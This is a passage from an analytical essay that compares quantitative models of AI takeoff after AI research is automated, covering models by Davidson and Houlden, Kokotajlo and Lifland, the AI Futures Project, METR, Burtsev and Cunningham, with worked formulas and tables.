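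| None | 1.7 | Accelerates |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 1.19 | Accelerates slightly |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 0.85 | Slows down |

If AI companies improve their software by more than 0.7/0.17, or about 4.1, orders of magnitude (about 13,000-fold) before they fully automate research, the feedback loop will be too weak to accelerate when it begins. Davidson and Houlden assume three orders of magnitude, which leaves little margin. A company that needs less software improvement to reach full automation, because it has more computers, gets a stronger loop.

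However, the straight line doesn't quite match their other estimates. They put the limits 6 to 16 orders beyond full automation, with a midpoint of 11. If full automation is itself three orders beyond today's software, the limits are 14 orders from today, not 10. *r* would then fall by only 0.12 per order, would still be 1.34 at full automation and would not reach one until 5.8 orders from now. This correction favours acceleration, while the larger deduction for experiments counts against it. Neither is small compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1.

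The same rule shows how long acceleration can last once it begins. Let *r*₀ be the value at full automation and *D* the distance to effective limits. Then

$$r = r_0\left(1-\frac{x}{D}\right), \qquad\text{which equals 1 when}\qquad x = D\left(1-\frac{1}{r_0}\right)$$

Progress accelerates only over the first 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the distance, which is one sixth for the median *r*₀ of 1.2. In the next table, one order of magnitude counts as one year of overall AI progress, or eight doublings of software in Davidson and Houlden's units. The other constants keep their median values.

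| *r*₀ | Limits 6 orders away: orders of acceleration | Peak pace, relative to initial pace | Limits 16 orders away: orders of acceleration | Peak pace, relative to initial pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 3 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 40 | 11.6 | More than 10,000 |

At the median *r*₀, the distance to the limits hardly affects how fast progress becomes. Software progress that starts at 8 times the old pace peaks at less than 10 times if the limits are 6 orders of magnitude away and at about 12 times if they are 16 away. In the first year, the company gets 3.4 years' worth of overall AI progress with the nearer limits and 5.1 with the farther ones. But at the top of the range for *r*₀, progress is very fast with the nearer limits and so fast with the farther ones that the result is hard to take literally.

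Erdil and Barnett (2025), whose view Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. The two positions are closer than they sound if "last" means "keep accelerating", because at median values the acceleration ends after 1.8 orders. But progress would still be fast then, and by the same rule it would fall back to its initial pace after about 3.5 orders and stay above the old human pace for about six. A sceptic would therefore have to argue that *r* begins below one or falls much more steeply than the straight line.

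Davidson and Houlden say that their rule, a straight-line decline in *r*, could easily be wrong in either direction. *r* might fall faster if further gains require huge experiments that the company can't run, or it might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits. If *r* stayed at 1.2 until that last order of magnitude, the median case would produce ten years' worth of progress in a little over ten months, compared with 4.4 years' worth in a year under the straight-line decline. Nobody has measured how *r* changes as software improves, yet the shape of its decline matters more here than whether the limits are 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away.

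Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives human population as an example of returns that were high for a long time. More people produced more food and more ideas for farming, so each doubling took less time than the one before. Population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. It has not doubled again since 2000. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because food ran out. So an accelerating process can stop long before it reaches a physical limit, for reasons that are not apparent from its earlier growth.

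### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden combine these estimates by running their model many times with values drawn at random from the ranges for the initial speed-up, *r*, the distance to the limits and the penalty for parallel work. In 57 per cent of the runs, software improvements alone compress at least three years of AI progress into one year. In 18 per cent they compress at least ten. (The runs they compare with the gradual version, described in the previous section, differ by a point or so.)

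Three years of AI progress is a large step, equivalent to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, might let a company run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and considerably more capable.

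Whether the company achieves three years' worth of progress depends on the initial speed-up and, somewhat more, on *r*. Since software accounts for half of progress, three years' worth requires six years' worth of software improvement. If *r* stayed at one, the company would need an initial speed-up of at least sixfold, which has a 60 per cent chance under the paper's assumptions. But six years' worth of software improvement takes 24 doublings, and *r* changes the pace with each one. With the penalty for parallel work at its median, a company whose *r* was 0.6 would fall short even if it started at 32 times the old pace, while one whose *r* began at 3.6 would need to start at only twice the old pace. The chance that *r* begins above one is also close to 60 per cent, so three years' worth of progress is somewhat more likely than not.

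Ten years' worth of progress is much harder to achieve. The limits have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, which has a 60 per cent chance in the simulation, and *r* usually has to start above one, which has a 58 per cent chance. Multiplying these gives 35 per cent, but it happens in only about half that share of simulation runs, because *r* falls along the way and often drops below one too soon.

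These numbers depend on several assumptions. The company's computers stay the same, which Davidson and Houlden regard as conservative, since in practice the company would probably keep buying more. Nobody slows the work down to understand the new systems or to make sure they are safe. Each doubling of effective compute continues to add as much capability as it has in recent years, and no radically new approach to AI appears. Doublings might add less capability if good training data becomes expensive to produce, or more if new algorithms gain more from each doubling than present ones do.

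They also tried allowing for the time it takes to train each new AI. If progress becomes twice as fast, a training run that used to take four months has to finish in two to avoid delaying progress. The company can do this by using one doubling of software to make training faster instead of making the AI better. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six. This barely changed the results, which were 57 per cent for three years and 19 per cent for ten. The same rule also softens any slowdown, because a company whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs, so the two effects partly offset each other.

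The distance to the limits remains the weakest input. In a later online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, the author who estimated it accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

A wider range would do this only in runs where *r* is well above one. With *r*₀ at 1.2, even limits 30 orders of magnitude away would raise the peak to only about twice the initial pace. A fairly widened range would also include limits closer than six orders, and runs with limits less than three orders away could not produce three years of progress. So if the rule for *r* is right, the 18 per cent is probably too low. It is less clear whether the 57 per cent should be higher or lower.

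### A large speed-up without a runaway

The initial jump happens even if *r* is below one, though it then fades. The feedback loop matters mainly for what happens after the jump, so the common argument that the loop will die out is not enough to dismiss a fast takeoff.

Suppose software progress becomes 8 times as fast at full automation, *r* stays at 0.7 and the computers stay the same. With Davidson and Houlden's other median values, each doubling of software takes 9 per cent longer than the one before, and after *t* months the pace relative to the old one is about

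$$\frac{8}{1 + t/4}$$

Progress is four times as fast as the old pace after four months, twice as fast after a year, and back at the old pace after a little more than two years. In the first year the company still gets nearly four years' worth of software progress. That amounts to about 1.9 years of AI progress overall, compared with four if *r* were exactly one. First-year progress doesn't change suddenly as *r* crosses one, and the difference between a speed-up that fades and one that sustains itself becomes obvious only later.

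The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a higher figure from a technical note posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026. According to the post, the note's author set *r* to 0.7, kept his own median values for everything else, and got 3.5 years of progress in the first year without any growth in compute. The post doesn't list those values, but they must be more favourable than Davidson and Houlden's. With their constants, 3.5 years would require an initial speed-up of about 30, close to the top of their range, even if *r* did not fall at all during the year. The note's qualitative point still holds, but the size of its speed-up comes mostly from assumptions about the jump.

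*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* goes too far in concluding that the large speed-up is robust and does not depend on the runaway. The speed-up depends on whether AI researchers can make progress without more computers for experiments, which is just as uncertain as *r*. If compute severely limits research, the speed-up will be small and the feedback loop weak. So although the speed-up and the runaway are calculated separately, if one happens, the other probably will too.

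If the company's computers keep multiplying, some of the speed-up lasts. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits Greenblatt with the point that automation helps even without a runaway, and works out how much. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and new computers double the company's AI workforce. The extra researchers produce half a doubling of software, which adds half a doubling to the workforce, which produces a further quarter of a doubling, and so on. In total, the workforce doubles

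$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times, or twice when *r* is 0.5, for every doubling that the company pays for. At an *r* of 0.9 it doubles ten times. Human researchers give a company no such multiplier, since better AI software doesn't create more of them. The loop resembles a reactor just short of the size at which it could sustain itself, where every neutron from outside still sets off a long chain of fissions before the reaction dies out.

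Davidson adds that AI researchers would also increase faster than human ones do now, because their number and quality would rise with compute. His quick best guess is that both effects together would make software progress 3.3 times as fast as today. If hardware continued to supply the other half of AI progress at its present rate, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. Unlike the eightfold jump on fixed computers, this speed-up would not fade while compute kept growing exponentially. If compute growth slowed, progress would slow too.

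## How takeoff models set the starting point

Takeoff models measure between different milestones, so the same events can give different takeoff lengths. Suppose AI becomes able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work in 2028, all of an AI company's coding in 2030 and all cognitive work in 2032, and then far surpasses people at everything in 2033. Tom Davidson's 2023 measure runs from a fifth of the work to all of it, so this takeoff lasts four years. The AI Futures Project counts from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes three years. Davidson and Houlden would start counting only in 2032.

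A modeller must also choose a scale for the AI's level and a rule for how much research the AI does at each level. These choices determine whether, in the model, an advanced project gains more speed from automation than one far behind.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson's 2023 model for the funder Open Philanthropy measures AI's level by the effective compute of the largest training run, which rises with better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending. Automation starts when AI could "readily" take over 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year, and that the world has enough computers to run it in place of everyone who does those tasks. Takeoff ends when AI could readily take over all cognitive tasks.

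His best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all the tasks as to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In favour of a small gap, he pointed out that a chimpanzee perhaps couldn't do a fifth of human work even if it had evolved to do it, yet the human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Training an AI model three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times the compute. The argument for a large gap is that machines often do part of a job by methods that never extend to the rest. For example, people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the remainder.

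Without AI help with research, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth would slow to about 0.4 once the largest training run used such a large share of the world's AI chips that the share could hardly increase. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment raised this estimate to twelve years, and letting AI do part of the research cut it to about five.

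In Davidson's model, AI's contribution to research grows gradually as effective compute rises. Davidson thought that AI able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks would do 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The simulation also tracks how many copies of the AI the available computers can run.

The result depends heavily on how much computation is needed to train human-level AI. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 FLOP (arithmetic operations) using 2020 algorithms. He also gave probabilities for a median of about 10^31 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth as much.

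| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than three years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than ten years | 80% | 90% |

A lower requirement limits how large the gap can be. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and AI could do less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, so the 20 per cent mark had to lie between that run and human level. If human level requires 10^36 operations, this range spans about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which is enough for a gap of eight. If it requires 10^31, the range spans only about 6.5, which rules out the largest gaps that Davidson considered.

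The gap also takes less time to cross if human-level AI requires less compute, because spending has more room to grow. Suppose the largest training run uses 1 per cent of the world's AI chips when AI reaches the 20 per cent mark. The developer could then increase its compute a hundredfold with existing chips, which would cover two orders of magnitude of the gap. If human-level AI requires a lot of compute, the largest run might already use half of all AI chips at that mark, and could then only double. Further growth would have to wait for new factories and better chips.

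A lower requirement means today's AI is closer to human level. Extra researchers can then save fewer years, but the final part of the progress to human level takes less time. This is mostly because of how much a project can still increase its spending, which doesn't depend on how capable its AI is.

The starting point also depends on which tasks are counted. The median takeoff in the Open Philanthropy simulation lasts 4.3 years instead of 2.9 if one counts only tasks in software and hardware research. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would be able to automate a fifth of research tasks before a fifth of all tasks. The takeoff is longer because it is measured from an earlier point on the same path.

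The forecast from Davidson's model is out of date. According to the AI Futures Project, his settings gave human-level AI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Dividing human years by a multiplier

In the takeoff supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland define AI's level by the jobs it can do instead of by its effective compute. They start from the superhuman coder, followed by the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. A *superintelligent AI researcher* exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

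For each interval they estimated how long people would need without any help from AI, on a fixed stock of computers. They then divided this time by a *progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of unaided software progress that fit into one week with AI's help. The multiplier grows along the way, and they assumed that it does so exponentially. If people alone would need *H* years, and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂ as the work goes from start to finish, the interval takes

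$$T = \int_0^1 \frac{H\,dp}{m_1\,(m_2/m_1)^{p}} = \frac{H}{m_1}\cdot\frac{1-m_1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

where *p* is the share of the work already done. Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, *H* is four years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25:

$$T = \frac{4}{5}\times\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{5}}{\ln 5} = 0.8\times\frac{0.8}{1.61}\approx 0.40 \text{ years}$$

The calculated interval is a little under five months. It would have been nearly ten months if the multiplier had stayed at 5, and about two months if it had been 25 from the start. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported a median of 0.3 years because they also allowed a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which would make the interval zero. The same formula reproduces their medians for the two later intervals.

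| Interval | Years people alone would need | Progress multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

On these central estimates, 118 years of human research take about ten months. The first interval takes nearly half of that time, although it contains the least work, because the multiplier is still low. Suppose the first AI to automate coding is already halfway to a superhuman researcher, measured in human years of work. The multiplier would then be about 11, and the remaining two human years would take six or seven weeks. The two human years it skipped would have taken more than three months. A slightly more skilled AI at the starting marker therefore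 shortens the takeoff by a larger share than the share of research it skips.

The human-only times are much less certain than the formula that uses them. To get the figure of 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have done ten years' worth of research, at 2025's rate, by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. They assumed people would need five more years to get from there to the best researcher, which raises the total by half, from 10 to 15. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps further on, so the total has to rise by half twice more, to 33.75, which takes another 19 years. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the total would double from 10 to 20 and then have to double twice more, to 80, which would take people another 60 years.

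So doubling one guess more than triples the answer, and the guesses are rough. The 80 per cent range for the interval before superintelligence runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Three or four professional forecasters, depending on the interval, also gave estimates and expected a slower takeoff. Their combined median was 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, and one year for the next interval.

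Kokotajlo and Lifland also held training compute fixed, so their model predicts slower progress than a real project would make if it kept buying computers. The difference is small when software improves as fast as in the table, but large when software progress stalls.

### Automating coding, then research taste

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It also measures an AI's level by effective compute, but then converts this into two skills, coding and *research taste*. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and drawing the right lessons from the results.

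The starting marker is an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff while using 5 per cent of the company's compute. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which also has to be thirty times as fast as the people it replaces. The new definition of a superhuman AI researcher is also less demanding than the old one. It requires research taste that matches the best human researcher's, using 1 per cent of the compute, but does not require a set number of copies.

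The two skills affect research in different ways. Coding, together with compute, determines how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. In outline, research effort is

$$R = T\left(w\,\tilde{C}^{\,\rho} + (1-w)\,\tilde{L}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *T* is taste, *C̃* is experimental compute, *L̃* is coding labour and *w* is the weight on compute. The tildes mean that both inputs already include an allowance for diminishing returns. For coding labour this is roughly a square root, so 900 times as many coders count as 30 times the labour. The expression in brackets has the same form as the earlier formula for labour and compute, with the modellers' median for ρ at about −0.155.

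With equal weights and fixed compute, 900 times the coding labour would give 4.4 times as many experiments, and no amount of labour could give more than about 88 times as many. Taste has no such ceiling in this formula, because it multiplies the whole result. In the model's default settings, the best researcher in a thousand has about 3.7 times the taste of the median one. Replacing a median researcher's judgement with that researcher's therefore raises the result almost as much as 900 times the coding labour would, and needs no extra compute.

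Two companies could automate coding on the same day and still differ in how soon AI can run their research. If one company's AI already has good research taste, meaning it chooses experiments well, it needs few further improvements. If the other's AI codes brilliantly but chooses experiments badly, the company can run more experiments at first but then has to wait for the AI to get better at choosing them.

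After AI takes over all the research, the modellers ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate. They call this a *taste-only singularity*. It requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Let *b* be the time that one doubling of the AI speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. In the AI Futures Project's median case,

$$b = 2^{\,0.315/0.248\,-\,1}\approx 1.2$$

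so each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In the old AI 2027 model, *b* was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take 15 months with *b* at 0.7 and 32 months with *b* at 1.2. With *b* at 0.7, the doublings would also all fit into twenty months, however many there were, if nothing stopped them. The new model's range includes both outcomes. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent they get faster at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

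The company's compute also grows in the new model, so capability can keep rising after improvements in research taste alone no longer accelerate it. In December 2025, Lifland's version gave superintelligence a 26 per cent chance of following the automated coder within one year and a 43 per cent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and building hardware and in the wider economy.

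Takeoff also tends to be faster in simulations where automation comes early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a *b* below about 0.7, roughly twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the modellers chose to link the rate at which coding improves to the rate at which taste improves, and partly because anything that makes AI more useful to research speeds up progress both before and after coding is automated.

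Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more computers, and the first methods that work may use them very inefficiently. The AI would then start with a huge workforce and large, easy efficiency gains to make, so the takeoff could be extremely fast. The disagreement is about whether a late start means that AI research is hard to speed up, or only that one ingredient was missing while everything else improved.

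### When the automated coder arrives

For the first version of the model, the modellers predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in AI *time horizon* and guessing how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up progress before it can automate coding. The old model assumed that a lasting twofold speed-up in research would double the growth rate for good, although faster research also uses up easy improvements faster. It also overestimated the speed-up from AI partway to a superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder makes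 research five times as fast, the intended rule gave an AI halfway there, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, a speed-up of more than two. A programming error made the intermediate values even higher. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each account for about one of the other three years.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

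A later update in 2026 moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and added two other ways of dating the marker, company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The AI Futures Project now gives coding uplift the most weight. In its simplest version, the part of the uplift above one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time left is

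$$5\times\log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which, counted from mid-2026, ends in spring 2028. With a requirement of 32, the value in the full model's median case, the wait is only three and a half months longer. A present uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 would delay the date by five months. This marker can move a long way without changing the date much, because an exponential trend covers the extra distance quickly.

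All three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive gave similar answers, which the modellers found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for this round, also considered the model overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

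They also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that AI had progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's median forecast. All these dates now assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing progress.

For the period after the marker, the same update added the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can use a software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which has the opposite effect.

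### One parameter and twenty-one years

The strongest criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns its use of time horizons, and comes from METR, the research organisation that measures them. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) points out that changing a single parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

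Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one working day and needs one 256 times as long, or about one working year. Its horizon must double eight times. If every doubling takes four months, the AI gets there in 32 months. If the first takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it gets there in 23 months. If each takes 10 per cent more, it needs 46 months. With sixteen doublings to go, the AI would need 33 months if doublings shortened at that rate and twelve years if they lengthened. These cases are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

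The modellers had a reason to expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to be easier than the last. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, and steady doubling would never make it so. But this doesn't show when growth becomes faster than steady doubling. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that a steady exponential trend delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, with his other settings unchanged. With the faster doubling time of about four months, it came in 2030. The later switch to coding uplift partly answers METR's objection, though present uplift is also hard to measure.

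METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its level of AI is again effective compute, the product of compute *C* and software level *S*. This determines *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly further progress automates the rest. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If there are *L* of them, each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*) units of labour, and software improves at the rate

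$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

As before, β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from labour and compute, respectively, so α here already includes the penalty for duplicated work.

Because *f* approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it, full automation has no arrival date. The note's main marker is 99 per cent, which the median simulation reaches in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

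The distance depends heavily on where the marker is set. At the middle of METR's range for *v*, going from 50 to 90 per cent automation takes 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes 5.7, and going from 50 to 99.9 per cent takes 8.5. The Figure for 99 per cent is three orders of magnitude at the fast end of the range and more than eight at the slow end.

Automation itself adds less than these large research outputs suggest. α is about 0.21 at the middle of METR's ranges. If AI goes from doing a third of the research tasks to doing 99 per cent, people can put 67 times as much labour into each remaining task, but the same company with the same computers works only about 2.4 times as fast. Compute growing 2.6-fold a year would produce the same gain in about sixteen months. Most of the growth in research output by 2035 therefore comes from more compute.

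The formula also allows for human-level workers from outside. If 900 times as many researchers became available and could do the tasks that AI can't, *L* would rise 900-fold and research would go about four times as fast. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, this speed-up does not depend on the starting point, whether AI was already doing a third of the tasks or 99 per cent.

METR says the model is meant to forecast when automation comes, not how fast AI improves afterwards. It leaves out superhuman research taste, which could make the later stages much faster, and assumes that AI work can never replace the remaining human work. Its assumption that labour can keep making up for scarce compute, by contrast, makes the forecast faster. The arrival date is most sensitive to β, the difficulty parameter, and *v*, the speed of automation. The model puts 99 per cent automation after 2036 only if difficulty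 is high and automation is slow. That result also depends on compute growing quickly until 2029 and slowing only gradually after that.

### Feedback, difficulty and delay

The models so far tie the start of automation to a job or a share of tasks. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that progress becomes self-amplifying when the help an improvement in AI gives to later research more than offsets the added difficulty of the next improvement, which need not happen at any particular level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition from elasticities.

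Burtsev measures capability *x* on a scale from 0 for present AI to 1 for the limit of the current research approach. Capability rises at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = q\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

Here *q* is the pace that people and resources would achieve without extra help from AI. *f*(*x*) now measures how productive research is, and it falls as improvements get harder. Φ is the accumulated help from better AI. It depends on the AI that existed a time τ earlier, because a company has to evaluate an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the improvement can help.

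The stability condition compares the new help with the new difficulty:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of this gain that survives the whole development process. The difficulty σ is the rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if ℛ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A laboratory could raise χ without a more capable AI by checking and using the AI's results more efficiently.

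In the worked scenarios, χ is now ½ and approaches 1 as capability rises, while σ is 2/(1 − *x*). Burtsev puts human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. When *a* is 3, the condition changes with capability as follows.

| Capability *x* | Surviving fraction χ | Difficulty σ | ℛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (present) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 (human level) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
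| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

The process amplifies itself only between AI levels of about 0.11 and 0.30, well below human level. Feedback still shortens the time to human level from 24 years to 12.9, and the time from there to superintelligence from 72 years to 11.8. ℛ is below 1 throughout that second interval, so further improvements don't amplify themselves, but progress is still fast because the pace depends on all the help AI has provided so far. That accumulated help makes research about three and a half times as productive at human level and nearly nine times as productive at superintelligence.

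The gain, *a*, matters more than the starting capability in these scenarios. From the same start, an *a* of 0.5 gives 53 years between human level and superintelligence, an *a* of 6 gives 2.7 years, and an *a* of 15 gives less than six months. At present values of χ and σ in the model, ℛ is *a*/4. Nobody has measured *a*, so we cannot use the model to determine whether today's AI research is above or below the threshold.

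Defining human level as 0.6 instead of 0.5 would not change ℛ or the path of capability. But if *a* is 3, nearly three years that had counted as after human level would count as before it.

Extra human-level labour from outside the loop, such as emulations, would raise *q* and speed up progress without changing ℛ, much as feeding extra neutrons into Fermi's pile did not change its *k*. The delay also limits what the new labour can do. If ℛ is 2 and improvements take six months to feed back into research, a small gain cannot double more than once every six months, however many researchers there are. AI workers would remove some of this limit if they shortened the development cycle, but not if they only tried more ideas.

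Burtsev also shows that measuring one laboratory alone may give the wrong starting point. Suppose each of two laboratories has an ℛ of 0.8 from its own improvements and gains another 0.3 from the other's. Each is below the threshold alone, but together they have an ℛ of 1.1, so improvements that pass back and forth between them amplify. Open publication could therefore do more to start a self-amplifying process than adding staff at either laboratory.

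The years in these scenarios are illustrative, as Burtsev acknowledges. He based the 24-year path without feedback on expert surveys, one of which gives 2050 as the median date for human-level AI. But the experts presumably allowed for some help from AI. Using their date for a world without such help counts part of the speed-up twice, which makes all the scenarios with feedback too early if the experts are right. The stability condition does not depend on this date.

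### The markers compared

These models start from different markers, so one can compare their takeoff times only after converting them to the same interval. The table's last column gives the effect of moving a marker within each model.

| Model | How it places the AI | Where automation starts | How research labour changes | What happens when the marker moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, for Open Philanthropy | Effective compute of the largest training run | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI does more research tasks as effective compute rises | Counting only research tasks lengthens the median takeoff from 2.9 to 4.3 years |
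| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Jobs that AI can do | Superhuman coder | The progress multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000 | Starting halfway to the superhuman researcher removes over two thirds of that interval |
| AI Futures Project | Effective compute, converted into coding skill and research taste | Automated coder | Coding adds experiments, and taste makes each more valuable | Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the start by 3.5 months in the simple version |
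| METR | Effective compute, converted into a share of research tasks | Gradual, with 99% as the main marker | People concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do | Going from 99% to 99.9% takes nearly three more orders of magnitude |
| Burtsev | A scale from present AI to the limit of the current approach | Gradual, with self-amplification when ℛ exceeds 1 | AI's help raises research productivity after a delay | Moving human level from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts nearly three years between intervals, with *a* at 3 |

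## How strongly today's AI speeds up AI research

Burtsev's model depends on a gain that nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues divide the same feedback loop into three parts that AI companies could measure, and put rough numbers on them. With a constant staff and constant computers, progress keeps accelerating if

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research response}\times\text{capability response}>1$$

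All three are elasticities. The *return to research* is how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises. It is *r* without the factor α, because it counts all research effort, not just labour. The *research response* is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The *capability response* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In Epoch's data, the score rises by 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

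Suppose a company makes its algorithms ten times as efficient. Further improvements are now harder to find, so with a return of one, the company needs ten times the research effort to keep up its pace. Its AI is also 15 points more capable. If those 15 points raise research effort tenfold, the pace stays the same. If they raise it twentyfold, progress speeds up, and if they raise it fivefold, progress slows.

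Each of the three numbers can change as AI advances. The research response was close to zero when language models could barely write a sentence. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The response could fall again once people or experiments become the bottleneck. The return to research falls as algorithms approach their limits.

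The capability response looks steadier, since scores have risen in nearly a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute. But this assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute, and some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing until the company buys more computers. In that case, a company whose algorithms were already too good for its hardware would gain nothing from automating algorithm research. They also suggest a reason why reality may be kinder. Companies have expected to have more compute every year, so they have looked for algorithms that suit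 large runs. AI researchers with a fixed set of computers could look for other kinds.

### Growth spurts

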